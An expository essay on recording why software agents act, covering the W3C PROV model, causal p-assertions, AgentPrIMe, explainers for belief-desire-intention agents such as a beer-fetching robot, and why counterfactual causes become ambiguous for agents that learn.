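# Recording Why an Agent Acted: The Limits of Provenance for Agents That Adapt and Learn

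## What is a provenance record of an agent's action?

The provenance of a thing is everything that caused it to be as it is, according to *AgentPrIMe*, Miles, Groth and colleagues' method for designing agent systems whose results users can check. People use provenance to judge whether a painting is authentic or a scientific result is valid, and to find where a fault entered a manufacturing process. Software agents are programs that act on someone's behalf and have some control over what they do. An agent may book a room, reject a loan application or forward a patient's file, and somebody may later want to know why. A provenance record is documentation from which that person can work out the answer.

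### Logs and provenance

Suppose a traveller asks a booking assistant for a hotel in Lisbon at no more than 150 euros a night. The assistant receives the request, looks up the day's exchange rate, searches a hotel database, receives two offers and books the more expensive one, at 140 euros with free cancellation, over a room at 120 euros without it. A log of this run would list those five events in order, each with its time. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a log as a record of the events in an organisation's systems and networks, so a list of events is enough to count as a log. (For agents, the ordered record of what the agent received, produced and did in one run is usually called a trace.) The log shows that the exchange-rate lookup came before the booking, but the order of events doesn't show whether the lookup affected the choice of room.

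*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for agents built on large language models, makes this separation in its definitions. It represents a run as a graph in which each event has a timestamp but links between events never represent time, so a step does not count as depending on another just because it came later.

*Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026), a study of security exposure in language-model agents, builds two graphs from the same events and so makes the difference easy to see. Its sequence graph joins each event to the next and does nothing else. Its influence graph adds provenance links under four rules:

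- a write to a stored value links to a later read of that value;
- a tool result that contains an identifier, such as a transaction number, links to a later tool call that contains the same identifier;
- tool calls that the model issued in one message link to that message;
- a tool call links to its own result.

Under the identifier rule, the record links the hotel search to the booking, because the booking call contains the number of an offer that the search returned. It does not link the exchange rate to the booking. The record includes more information than the log did, but it does not show what the traveller most wants to know, which is why the agent chose the 140-euro room over the 120-euro one. Both offers came from the same search, so the link to that search does not explain the choice.

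### The PROV model

Organisations that want to exchange provenance records need a shared vocabulary. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published one called PROV in 2013. Its core data model, *PROV-DM* (2013), has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a chart, a car or an idea. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent is something that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. The main relations have names in the past tense. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity, and one entity *wasDerivedFrom* another.

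W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a newspaper chart about crime. A blogger, Betty, thinks she has spotted an error in the chart and retrieves its provenance. An illustration activity used a table of figures by region to generate the chart. An earlier activity had used a government data set and a list of regions to generate that table. A man named Derek was associated with both activities and acted on behalf of a company, Chart Generators Inc. Every arrow in such a record points from the later thing to the earlier one, so Betty can trace the chart back to each place where the error might have come in.

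An activity can use one entity and generate another without the second being derived from the first. An artist may mix a paint while making a picture and never put it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the picture, yet few people would say the picture was derived from that paint. W3C therefore treats *wasDerivedFrom* as a further claim, which requires that one entity had some influence on the other, but it does not specify how to establish this. The booking assistant's exchange rate may likewise have had no influence on the result. A reader also cannot safely chain derivations together. *The Rationale of PROV* (Moreau, Groth and colleagues, 2015) reports that the working group could not agree that if A derives from B and B from C, then A derives from C, so the standard does not require it.

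PROV's use of "agent" often causes confusion. Moreau and colleagues explain that the word already had several meanings in computing, and that the group chose to define an agent only by its responsibility for something. A person, a company or a piece of software can therefore be an agent. In a PROV record of the Lisbon booking, the assistant, the firm that runs it and the traveller might all appear as agents, although only the assistant is one in the sense AI researchers use. The standard has a term for a plan, meaning a set of steps by which an agent intends to achieve some goals, but no term for the goal itself.

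### Causes, reasons and three kinds of assertion

Miles, Munroe and colleagues, a group that included two later contributors to PROV, had already addressed goals in *Modelling the Provenance of Data in Autonomous Systems* (2007). They argued that the provenance systems of the time recorded what had happened but not why. This omission matters little for a service that only reacts to requests. It matters more when agents set their own goals, because the intent behind each process can no longer be determined from the system's design.

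Their record consists of assertions. Each component of the system makes assertions about its own part in the process and signs them digitally, so that others can hold it to account. They call these p-assertions and distinguish three kinds. An interaction assertion documents a message between two components, and either the sender or the receiver can make it. An actor state assertion documents the condition of a component when it sent or received a message, such as the time on its clock or the staff on duty. A relationship assertion, or more plainly a causal assertion, connects an effect to its causes, as in "this message went out because that one came in" or "because the component was in this state". For the booking assistant, an interaction assertion would document the message with the two offers, an actor state assertion would document the 150-euro limit, and a causal assertion would tie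 the booking to both.

Miles and colleagues use a but-for test to give "because" one meaning across very different components. C caused E if E would not have occurred had C not occurred, all else being equal. For example, the exchange-rate lookup was not a cause of the booking if the assistant would still have booked the 140-euro room without it. The traveller's request was a cause, since there would have been no booking without it. Philosophers know cases where the test gives the wrong answer, such as when either of two events would have been enough alone, but it can be applied to messages, states and rules alike.

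The same paper defines a reason as the intention behind an event. Its example is a program that displays the time. The causes of the display include the program reading the machine's clock and somebody running the program. The reasons include the programmer's intention that the program show the time and the user's intention to find it out. Often a reason is also a cause, since the process wouldn't have started without the intention. But a list of triggers can be correct and still unhelpful if it omits the reasons. Hunger caused a person to eat an orange, but an observer who knows only that doesn't know that the person likes oranges and is avoiding meat because of a diet.

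The but-for test defines what a causal assertion means but doesn't establish that the assertion is true. In the 2007 model, the component itself records the assertion, and the store that holds it doesn't carry out the test. Wang and colleagues distinguish links more strictly by where they came from. They call a link instrumented if the software that runs the agent emitted it, inferred if a person or a model judged afterwards that it held, and declared if the agent reported it about itself. They rate declared links the weakest. Most links that express but-for dependence are inferred, because establishing them requires either tracking how information flowed through the run or intervening by removing an element, injecting a fault, or using replay, which means running the agent again from its recorded inputs and state, unchanged or with one element altered. The exception is a step that the surrounding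 software starts automatically on a given event, since the dependence then holds by construction and the software can log it directly.

Current systems also use the word "causal" more loosely than the 2007 paper did. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime for language-model agents that records "causal links", which it defines as structural relations among the runtime's own records, not claims about what in a message's content led to an action. This restriction is sensible, but a reader who finds a "causal link" in an agent's record has to check whether it is meant to imply that the action would not have happened otherwise.

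### The organ-donation example

Miles and colleagues tested their scheme on a simulated hospital process. The process begins with a donor data collector, either a doctor or a program working for one. Once the hospital's records show that a patient is dying, the collector can start an assessment of whether the patient's organs are suitable for donation. It asks a blood tester for tests and a consent obtainer for the family's decision. Both send their findings to a decision maker, which sends its decision to the doctor. One run of the simulation produced twelve assertions.

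| No. | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Actor state | The collector's goal: the decision is either yes or no |
| 2 | Actor state | The collector's goal: the decision equals the family's consent |
| 3 | Interaction | Collector to blood tester: test request |
| 4 | Causal | 3 happened in order to achieve 1 |
| 5 | Interaction | Collector to consent obtainer: consent request |
| 6 | Causal | 5 happened in order to achieve 1 |
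| 7 | Interaction | Blood tester to decision maker: test results |
| 8 | Causal | 7 is the result of 3 |
| 9 | Interaction | Consent obtainer to decision maker: the family's consent decision |
| 10 | Causal | 9 is a response to 5 |
| 11 | Interaction | Decision maker to doctor: the decision |
| 12 | Causal | 11 rests on 7 and 9 |

To find out who was responsible for the decision and why, a query starts at assertion 11 and looks for every causal assertion in which 11 is the effect. It finds assertion 12, which points to the test results (7) and the consent (9). Neither is a goal, so the query repeats the search for each. Assertion 8 links the test results to the test request, and assertion 4 links that request to goal 1. Assertion 10 links the consent to the consent request, and assertion 6 links that request to the same goal. The query stops when it reaches a goal of an autonomous agent (one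 that generates its own goals), and reports that agent as ultimately responsible and the goal as its reason. Here, the collector started the process because it wanted a yes or no on the patient's suitability, and the blood tester and the consent obtainer only reacted. The decision maker could not have supplied this answer alone, since it may not know which collector started the process.

Recording the goals also makes it possible to judge whether an outcome was successful and whether it was desirable. An outcome is successful if it fulfils the goal that led to it, so a "yes" or a "no" is a success and "inconclusive" is not. An outcome is desirable if it contradicts none of the goals that the responsible agent held when it started the process. Goal 2 is used only to judge desirability. If the family refuses and the decision is still "yes", the outcome is successful because it fulfils goal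 1, but undesirable because it contradicts goal 2.

Goal 2 also reveals a weakness. The backward search never reaches this goal because no causal assertion mentions it. Yet the collector might not have requested the family's consent at all if it had not held the goal of respecting their wishes. In that case, goal 2 was a cause of assertion 5 by the authors' own test, and the record lacks it because nobody had arranged for the collector to assert it. The authors acknowledge a similar gap concerning the family, who might have been found to share responsibility for the decision if the model had included them as an actor. The search also assumes that responsibility passes along every link, however long the chain. PROV's working group later declined to make a similar assumption about derivation.

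### Agents with fixed, frozen and changing behaviour

The donor data collector could record its goal because the goal was a separate item in a standard format, with a condition to check and the values that would satisfy it. Not every agent has such an item to copy into a record. For the Lisbon booking, several quite different assistants could all pick the 140-euro room.

The designers of a fixed-design agent write its rules for choosing actions, and those rules do not change in use. A hotel-booking assistant of this kind might have a rule to choose the cheapest room within the budget that has free cancellation. Someone can read that rule before any traveller uses the assistant.

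A frozen learned agent got its behaviour from training, and its parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, stay the same in use. An assistant of this kind passes the request and the two offers to a language model, which produces a booking call for the 140-euro room. The model contains no explicit rule about cancellation, though it may have learned a strong tendency to prefer refundable rates. Language models are normally frozen in this way. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes them as static because they cannot adapt their own parameters to new tasks or circumstances.

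A learning agent goes on changing its memory, skills or parameters in use. Gao and colleagues give a compact notation for this. They write an agent system as Π = (Γ, ψ, C, W), where Γ is the architecture that controls the order of steps, ψ the underlying model, C the context (the prompt and the memory) and W the available tools. After each task the system has a trajectory τ, the sequence of what it observed and did, and some feedback r. A function f then produces the system that will meet the next task:

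Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

For a frozen agent, Π′ is the same as Π. The feedback may be a number or a written comment, and any of the four parts may change.

The line between frozen and learning agents is less clear than the formula suggests. A frozen model also responds to what happened earlier in a conversation: if the traveller complains about the first booking, the second will probably differ. Gao and colleagues require a lasting effect on behaviour, which excludes following an instruction for the moment. By that standard, an assistant that starts each conversation afresh is frozen, however flexible it seems within one. Their category of self-evolving agents is narrower than that of learning agents. It requires that updates aim at better performance and that the agent can initiate some of its own learning. An assistant whose operator retrains it every night may not meet the second requirement,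 but it is still a learning agent because it can treat the same request differently from one month to the next.

The most important thing about a learning agent, for provenance, is where its changes are stored. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems in which several language-model agents work together, divides a single agent into its prompt, accumulated memory and neural parameters. It separates methods that change the text around a frozen model from methods that change the parameters. One example it gives of the first kind is AgentCourt, in which agents argue against each other in simulated courtrooms and build up a memory of statutes, practical experience and precedents. A person can read the entries in such a memory.

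Suppose the traveller in the Lisbon example once lost money on a room that could not be cancelled. One assistant writes a note in its memory, "prefers refundable rates", and reads it when the next request comes in. This knowledge is explicit, because it is held in a separate readable item with an author, a date and a place in the record. A second assistant keeps no notes. Its operator adjusts its parameters each night using the ratings travellers gave that day, and after some weeks it begins to favour refundable rooms. This knowledge is implicit, because it is spread over many parameters and no single one represents cancellation or this traveller's bad experience. Many assistants could learn in both ways. The note and the adjusted parameters may then each have made the assistant more likely to choose the 140-euro room, but a causal assertion can name only the note.

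## Why is recording easiest when behaviour is fixed at design time?

If the Lisbon hotel assistant's behaviour is fixed at design time, anyone who has its booking rule and the two offers can work out that it passed over the 120-euro room because the rule required free cancellation. The developer who wrote the rule also knew in advance that price, budget and cancellation terms could affect a booking, so they could arrange to record all three.

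AgentPrIMe, the design method that Miles and colleagues proposed for agent systems, makes a procedure of this. In its first phase, developers find the possible causes of each agent's actions and adapt the agents so that they record those causes as they act. (A second phase adds safeguards against false records.)

### Listing the causes in advance

Developers add AgentPrIMe to whatever method they already use to design agents. They need to define the types of agent in the system and the messages those types can exchange first, because until then they can't tell what there will be to record. If they wait until the design is finished, they have to redo some of it. In Prometheus, a method that starts with the overall architecture of a system and then designs the details of each agent, the right time to add AgentPrIMe is between those two stages.

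The developers then list what can make each type of agent act. Miles and colleagues begin with four kinds of cause: the agent's goals, its responsibilities, its rights and the messages it receives. Each has a matching causal assertion, so an agent can record that it acted to fulfil a goal, that the action was one of its responsibilities, that a right allowed it, or that it sent a message in response to another. In the organ-donation example, the blood tester might run a test because it received the collector's request, because testing is its responsibility, and because it has the right to use the patient's blood sample.

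Some design methods also use beliefs, intentions, motivations or protocols, so the list can be extended. Miles and colleagues use the but-for test to decide what belongs on it. Rights pass the test because an agent without the right to do something could not have done it. Most people wouldn't give a right as the reason for an action, just as they wouldn't explain a car journey by the driver's licence, but including rights helps anyone who later checks whether an agent had permission.

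The last step is to put a wrapper around each agent: code that records the messages going in and out, adds the causal assertions, and sends everything to a store. A wrapper can copy messages regardless of how the agent works, but it can't detect from outside which goal a message served. The agent's own logic has to trigger that part of the record, so a developer has to find where in the program each cause takes effect. Miles and colleagues say it may be possible to automate this modelling of causes if an agent's internal operations are explicit, for example if it works from written plans. They didn't build such a tool, but later researchers have done much of the work needed to automate the modelling for agents of this kind.

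AgentPrIMe is for agents that choose how to reach their goals, and it doesn't require developers to know what those agents will do. Miles and colleagues even avoided the term "aspect", which programmers use for code that they add at many points of a program, because to them it suggested a process fixed at design time. Developers do need to know the types of agent in advance, and through them the kinds of message and cause that can occur. The agents may combine these in an order nobody expected, and the wrappers will still record it.

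### Four conditions, tried on a beer robot

The procedure Miles and colleagues use seems to depend on four conditions, though they do not say in general terms which agents it suits. The possible causes must be finite in number, or the developer couldn't list them. They need names so that a causal assertion can refer to them. A person or a program must be able to read the rule that links a cause to an action. That rule must also be the same when somebody consults the record as when the agent acted, or they will explain the action by the wrong rule.

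Belief–desire–intention (BDI) agents come close to meeting all four. A BDI agent is a program with explicit beliefs (statements it treats as true), desires or goals (conditions it tries to bring about) and intentions (plans it has adopted). *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a domestic robot that fetches beer for its owner, taken from a textbook on Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. The robot has three main plans for dealing with a request.

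| Plan | Trigger | Condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | The goal that the owner has a beer | The robot believes there is beer in the fridge, and the owner is not over the daily limit | Go to the fridge, open it, take a beer, close it, go to the owner, hand over the beer, note that the owner has had another |
| Reorder | The same goal | The robot does not believe there is beer in the fridge | Order five beers from the supermarket, go to the fridge |
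| Refuse | Failure of that goal | The owner is over the daily limit | Tell the owner that the Department of Health does not allow it |

The robot opens the fridge only while carrying out the delivery plan, so the possible causes within its program are the owner's request, the goal that the request created, the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the day's count of beers, and the earlier steps. A developer can write this list before the robot serves anyone. Yan and colleagues made a similar list for the whole Jason language, with 26 types of event, such as a new goal, a removed belief or a failed action. Their logger is meant to record these same types for any Jason agent, whatever its beliefs are about.

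The list also covers cases where the cause is something missing, such as a belief. In one test, Yan and colleagues disabled the line that updates the robot's beliefs after a delivery. The robot ordered five beers, received them, and ordered five more. The ordinary console output showed two deliveries but no reason for the second. The tool's account showed that the robot had chosen the reorder plan, whose condition is that the robot does not believe there is beer in the fridge. The robot lacked many other beliefs too, and a reader can tell which missing belief mattered only from the plan's condition.

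Causes outside the program are harder to record. In another test, the researchers disabled the step of opening the fridge, so the robot failed to take a beer. The tool reported that the robot had abandoned its goal because taking the beer failed. It did not report that the fridge was shut, since the record covered the agent but not its environment. The set of causes was finite only because the researchers had limited it to the robot's program.

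Names cause less trouble. Jason gives plans and intentions identifiers, and each action belongs to a numbered intention. At the level of detail meant for programmers, the tool uses that number to explain an event eᵢ by an earlier event eⱼ:

ρ(eᵢ) = {eⱼ} if j < i, eⱼ created a goal, and both events belong to the same intention

If several events qualify, the tool takes the closest one, so it explains taking a beer by the goal that the owner has a beer. The researchers point out that opening the fridge was also a cause, but they chose to build explanations on goals. An identifier that works in a record may be little help to a reader. For example, when the robot refuses a request, the tool explains the robot's message by an intention that uses a plan called "p__3".

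Because the rules are readable, we can apply the but-for test without running the robot. If the robot had not believed there was beer in the fridge, the reorder plan would have applied instead of the delivery plan, so that belief was a cause of the delivery. Reading the rule can also correct what an agent reports about itself. The robot tells its owner that it may not give out more than ten beers a day. But the program refuses only if the owner has already had more than ten that day, so the robot would serve an eleventh.

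*The Secret Life of Traces*, by Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, describes a BDI agent whose rules are only partly readable. The agent finds its way around an office, using a separately trained neural network to choose which room to enter next. Its written rules exclude any room that is not adjacent. The network estimates the total future reward for each remaining room, and the agent takes the room with the highest estimate. If somebody asks why the agent didn't go straight to a distant room, an explainer can cite the rule about adjacent rooms. If they ask why it chose one neighbouring room over another, the explainer can report only that the chosen room had a higher estimate, not what made the estimate higher.

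Even a written rule can change. Suppose somebody lowers the robot's limit from ten beers to five in March, and in April the owner asks why it served a seventh beer one day in February. Anyone who reads the current program will conclude that the robot broke its rule. Jason also lets an agent gain or lose plans while running, and Yan and colleagues list both as events. The remedy is to keep the rule with the record. Ancona and colleagues built a logger that writes out the agent's beliefs and plans at the start of a reasoning cycle, which is one round of perceiving, choosing and acting. For an agent with a fixed design, one dated copy of the program would be enough for every record. It is less clear what to keep when an agent gets its plans from a language model. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues warn that such plans lack a stable symbolic structure and may make the agent harder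 to trace.

### From a trace and a plan library to an answer

Ancona and colleagues define a trace in a way that leaves room for what an explanation needs. It consists of the event that started the run, a sequence of pairs, and the state in which the run ended:

⟨run event, [(state₀, changer₀), (state₁, changer₁), …, (stateₙ, changerₙ)], final state⟩

A changer is anything that alters the agent's state, such as an action, a new goal or an update to a belief. Software that only checks whether an agent has followed a safety rule can read the changers and ignore the states. An explainer answering "why did you do X?" also needs the states, because the answer may depend on what the agent believed when it chose. It needs the plan library too, which is the set of plans the agent could choose from. The trace shows when the robot took a beer and what it believed, and the library connects those beliefs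 to the action.

Winikoff and colleagues, five of the six researchers behind the trace paper, wrote rules for making that connection. Their answer to "why did you do X at time t?" is a set of factors, each in one of three forms:

F ::= D:(G, t) | B:(C, t) | V:(P₁ < P₂, t)

The first means that the agent had the goal G, the second that it believed the condition C, and the third that it preferred plan P₂ to plan P₁. The time in each factor is when that factor took effect, which may be earlier than the action itself. The explainer finds the factors as follows:

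- if X is a step in a plan that the agent adopted for a goal, or in a plan for one of its subgoals, the goal is a factor;
- if the plan had a condition and the agent believed it to be true when it chose the plan, that belief is a factor;
- if another plan had the same trigger but its condition did not hold, the failure of that condition is a factor;
- if both plans were possible and the agent preferred one, the preference is a factor;
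- if X had a precondition of its own, the part of it that earlier steps had not already brought about is a factor.

The last rule keeps answers short. If a developer has declared that taking a beer requires an open fridge with beer in it, the explanation will mention the beer but not the open door, because the robot had just opened it. Developers often don't declare preconditions in Jason programs, in which case the explainer leaves them out. Preferences are also rare. Jason takes the first plan in the program whose condition holds, so the explainer usually reports which earlier plans were ruled out.

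The worked example is a robot that checks a series of squares for garbage and carries what it finds to another robot for burning. The explanation of why it picked up garbage at time 2 lists the relevant conditions and the goals it was pursuing, from checking the squares down to taking hold of the garbage. At time 1 the robot had no belief that there was garbage on its square, so it moved on and checked again. At time 2 it believed there was garbage, which ruled out the plan of moving on. Without the times, the robot would seem to have picked up the garbage partly because it believed there was some and partly because it didn't. Winikoff and colleagues added times to an earlier version of the theory to deal with agents that repeat the same plan.

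The explainer follows the structure of the program instead of applying the but-for test, and the two can give different results. Two of the beer robot's plans, deliver and reorder, include going to the fridge. If somebody asks why the robot went there before a delivery, the rules above will list its belief that there was beer in the fridge as one factor. Yet without that belief the robot would have ordered more beer and gone to the fridge anyway. Winikoff and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each step appears in only one plan, and they require a step that appears in several plans to have a different name in each. Once the trip to fetch a beer and the trip after an order have different names, the belief is a but-for cause of the first. So whether a causal claim is true can depend on how finely the developer divides the agent's actions.

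Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, address questions such as "why did the agent do X rather than Y?". They use a trace and the triggers and conditions of the agent's plans to look for a minimal set of events that show where Y became impossible. For the Lisbon booking, the arrival of the search result listing the 120-euro room without free cancellation might be the only event needed. Winikoff and colleagues report that, in an earlier evaluation, contrastive explanations of this kind supported trust and understanding better than full ones.

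An answer can also be correct but in the wrong terms for the person who asked. Yan and colleagues therefore want to produce explanations at three levels, for programmers, designers and users. A designer would be told that the robot refused because it had an intention to deal with the failure of a goal. The owner would rather hear that they have reached the daily limit. To produce that answer, somebody who knows the domain has to write down which events count as a refusal and what can cause one. The prototype doesn't include this user level. It also can't explain why an agent did not do something, and Yan and colleagues had not yet tested it with users.

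Developers can now get much of the automation that Miles and colleagues thought possible in 2007. The loggers for Jason record an agent's reasoning without requiring developers to rewrite its plans. Some manual work remains, though. Winikoff and colleagues translated the cleaning robot's plans and trace by hand into the form their explainer reads, a step they expect to automate. Their example is evidence that the rules work on a suitable record, but it doesn't show that a running system can produce one unaided.

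### Capturing the record in Prov-BDI4JADE

Sirqueira, Viana and colleagues argued in *Data provenance in multi-agent systems* (2018) for recording the provenance of agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and used a software framework called FProvW3C to record both. Sirqueira's doctoral thesis, *Sistemas Autônomos Explicáveis por meio de Proveniência de Dados* (2019), combined a later version of the framework with BDI4JADE, a Java platform for BDI agents. The result, Prov-BDI4JADE, stores its records in the terms of the PROV standard.

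In the first version of the framework, programmers had to put the recording instructions into the application itself. In one application, a health app that analyses gas readings, an agent sends an alert advising the patient to seek medical help if their methane reading is higher than their hydrogen reading. The programmer wrote that comparison into the code and, a few lines below, wrote the instruction that records the alert, with a description that includes "methane > hydrogen". The record contains the true reason for the alert only because the programmer typed it there. If a colleague changed the comparison without updating the description, every later record would give a false reason.

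Sirqueira reports three other problems with this version. The recording code and the application depended too closely on each other, the single central database limited how far the system could grow, and traffic to that database slowed the system down. He addressed the last two by giving each agent platform its own database and linking the databases into one body of records.

For the first problem he used aspects, the technique whose name Miles and colleagues had avoided. A programmer writes the recording code separately and specifies where it should run, such as "whenever an agent sends a message", and the compiler inserts it there. Sirqueira attached his aspects to the platform, at the places where it handles agents, beliefs, plans and intentions, so application developers don't have to add anything. This also avoids the worry about fixed processes, because the aspects depend on how BDI4JADE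 carries out any plan, not on which plans an agent will choose.

The examples in the thesis show that a record's usefulness depends on what each aspect captures. One aspect runs around the agent's reasoning cycle and stores a start time, an end time and the description "BDI - interpreter cycle". This record establishes that the agent went through a cycle, but not why it chose a plan. Sirqueira notes that a useful record must also capture the calls that handle beliefs, goals and deliberation, and connect them to the activity. Another aspect runs when an agent sends a message. It links the sender to the first recipient with PROV's *actedOnBehalfOf*, which the standard uses when one agent acts for another that shares the responsibility. Sending a message doesn't imply this. In one test program, two agents exchange "ping" and "pong", and neither acts for the other in any ordinary sense. Someone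 using these links to find out who was responsible for an action could easily blame the wrong agent.

Sirqueira also admits that the points of insertion can be difficult to identify uniquely. He adds that aspects often make software harder to develop further, because they may not match the structure of the code they modify. He considers this acceptable because his aspects affect only the platform and leave applications alone. But if the platform's developers rename or split a method, an aspect that refers to the old name may no longer run, and the record will then lack the events that aspect would have recorded.

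To test whether the records help people, Sirqueira ran a study with three groups of volunteers, all male undergraduates in information systems or software engineering at a college in Juiz de Fora, Brazil. The groups received data from the same runs of BDI4JADE's example programs, which include the ping-pong agents, an agent whose plans sometimes fail, and an agent that stacks blocks. One group had the platform's logs, another had the provenance records, and the third had both. The participants answered twenty factual questions about the runs and five questions about their experience. Sirqueira compared the groups' response times on each of the twenty questions, then compared the groups in pairs on six of them.

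He concludes that provenance is a sound way to make agents' reasoning transparent. The study's design makes it hard to tell how much of any benefit comes from recording causes. By his own account, the standard logs contain little detail, so participants with provenance records had information that was both fuller and better organised. A fairer comparison would have given one group all the same events without the causal links. Response times are also hard to interpret, because the logs were a text file, while participants had to query a database to read the provenance records. A student may have answered slowly because of the database, despite understanding the agent well.

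## What goes wrong with the idea of a cause when an agent learns?

The but-for test is easy to apply to the beer robot because its program stays the same when we imagine removing one of its beliefs. A learning agent's actions depend partly on its past experiences, and removing one experience can change the others. This problem arises even in a very simple agent.

### Three rewards and one choice

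The agent chooses again and again between two options, left and right, and keeps an estimate of what each one pays. Right always pays 0.4, and the agent already values it at 0.4. Left starts with an estimate of 0. The agent tries left once at random, and from then on it always picks the option with the higher estimate. After each reward it moves its estimate for that option halfway towards the reward:

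new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward − old estimate)

Left gives a reward of 1 on the first trial, so its estimate rises to 0.5. This is more than 0.4, so the agent picks left again. It receives 1 on the second and third trials too, and the estimate rises to 0.75 and then 0.875. On the fourth trial, the agent picks left. Which of the three rewards caused that choice?

The but-for test that Miles and colleagues use holds all else equal, but with a learning agent there is more than one way to do that:

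- **Drop one experience and keep the other two updates.** The estimate for left is then 0.75, whichever experience is missing. The agent still picks left, so none of the rewards was a cause.
- **Set one reward to 0 and keep the other two as they were.** The estimate for left becomes 0.75 if the first reward was 0, 0.625 if it was the second, and 0.375 if it was the third. Only 0.375 is below 0.4, so only the third reward was a cause.
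- **Set one reward to 0 and let the agent choose afresh from there.** The estimate for left falls to 0, 0.25 or 0.375, depending on which reward was 0. In each case the agent abandons left before the fourth trial, so all three rewards were causes.

The arithmetic is correct in all three cases. They differ in what "without this reward" means.

Asking how much each reward contributed doesn't help, because two reasonable measures rank the rewards in opposite orders. One measure is how much of the final estimate of 0.875 came from each reward. The third supplied 0.5, the second 0.25 and the first 0.125, because every update halves the effect of the earlier ones. The other measure is how low each reward could have been, with the others at 1, before the agent abandoned left. The first had to be more than 0.8, the second more than 0.3 and the third only more than 0.05. The first reward mattered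 most by this measure because the agent had no earlier good experience of left to make up for a poor one. The thresholds also show that whether a reward was a cause depends on what replaces it. The third reward was a cause if the alternative was 0, but not if the alternative was 0.1.

The agent can't settle the matter by reporting on itself, because it stores only a single number for left, and that number would be the same, 0.875, after one reward of 1.75. A wrapper could save every reward as it arrived, but someone would still have to decide what "without this reward" means.

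### When early experience selects later experience

If the first reward is 0, the answer depends on whether the agent's second and third trials stay as they were. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) gives a general account of this choice. One method, replay, takes the altered learner through the same recorded experiences. The other, which Rege calls conditional intervention, keeps the record fixed only up to the altered experience, then lets the learner collect its own data. The two methods agree if a model learns from a fixed data set, because what it has learned doesn't affect which examples come next. They can disagree if the learner's actions determine what it experiences.

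Rege alters an experience by letting the learner observe it without learning from it. If the two-option agent then chooses afresh, we get a fourth answer, that only the first reward was a cause. If the agent had not learned from that reward, its estimate for left would have stayed at 0 and it would have gone back to right. It would have kept picking left if it had not learned from the second or the third, because its estimate would still have been at least 0.5.

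| Change to one experience | Later experiences stay as recorded | The agent chooses afresh |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't learn from it | No reward is a cause | Only the first reward is a cause |
| Its reward is 0 | Only the third reward is a cause | All three rewards are causes |

Letting the agent choose afresh requires information that may not be in the log. If the agent had gone back to right after the first trial, it would have received 0.4 each time. We know this only because it is part of the example. The log contains three rewards from left and none from right. Rege proves more generally that two environments can produce the same data with the same probabilities, and give the same result for every possible replay, yet differ in what an altered learner would have experienced afterwards.

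An exception arises when the learner affects its later data only through the actions it chooses. We can then work out the effect from unaltered runs by giving more weight to those that the altered learner would have been more likely to produce. This works only if the unaltered learner had some chance of taking every action that the altered one would take. The two-option agent fails this condition because after its first trial it had no chance of picking right.

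Rege proves that an experience can even seem to have made the final policy worse under replay when, under intervention, it made the policy better. The paper illustrates this with a learner that tries the worse option, receives no reward, and therefore turns to the better one. But under the update rule in the paper's own example, a reward of zero doesn't change the policy, so the illustration conveys the general idea better than it explains the theorem.

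It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Rege shows that if the learner makes small updates and keeps trying all its options, the gap between the two methods shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The two-option agent is an extreme case because it moves halfway to each reward and stops exploring after one trial.

Larger agents often learn through online reinforcement learning, in which they repeatedly act, receive rewards and update their policy. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes a circular dependency in this training, in which experiences change the policy and the policy produces new experiences. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) splits the influence of an experience into two parts. The optimisation effect is the change it makes to the parameters, which carries through later updates. The sampling effect is the change it makes to the data the agent later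 collects.

They tested both on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. They predicted how removing groups of experiences would affect the policy, then checked by retraining it with freshly collected data. Predictions that included both effects had rank correlations with the outcome of 0.192 for Ant and 0.218 for HalfCheetah. Leaving out the sampling effect made almost no difference, with correlations of 0.191 and 0.218.

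This is only weak evidence that the sampling effect is small. The test covered two consecutive rounds of training, which gives an altered agent little time to gather different experiences. The low correlations also mean that both sets of predictions missed most of what determined the outcome. Liu and colleagues say that the sampling effect need not be small in every setting. They also found that whether an experience seems helpful or harmful can change with time. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some experiences that steadied the lander looked harmful within a single round but helped in the long run.

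### Joint causes in the Halpern–Pearl account

When we dropped one experience at a time, no reward counted as a cause of the fourth choice. Yet the agent would not have picked left if it had learned from none of them. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, developed a definition of causation to deal with cases like this, where the but-for test fails. It describes a situation with variables, and with equations that determine the value of one variable from the values of others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version, in which a fact or set of facts X is a cause of E if three conditions hold:

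1. X and E both happened.
2. If X had been different in some way, E would not have happened, perhaps with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Suppose an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down. If the fire needed both, each is a cause. If either would have been enough, the match and the lightning together are a cause, and Halpern calls each "part of a cause".

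Holding other variables at their actual values helps identify the cause when one potential cause preempts another. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle instead. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Nothing we can hold fixed at its actual value gives the same result for Billy's throw.

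For the two-option agent, any one of the three experiences alone would have raised the estimate for left to 0.5, which is higher than the estimate for right. The agent would prefer right only if all three were removed, so on this account the three together are the cause and each is part of it. This is more sensible than saying that nothing caused the choice, but it may not be much help to somebody who wants an explanation. If left had given a reward of 1 a hundred times, the cause would be all hundred experiences, and the explanation would be a list of everything the agent had learned about left.

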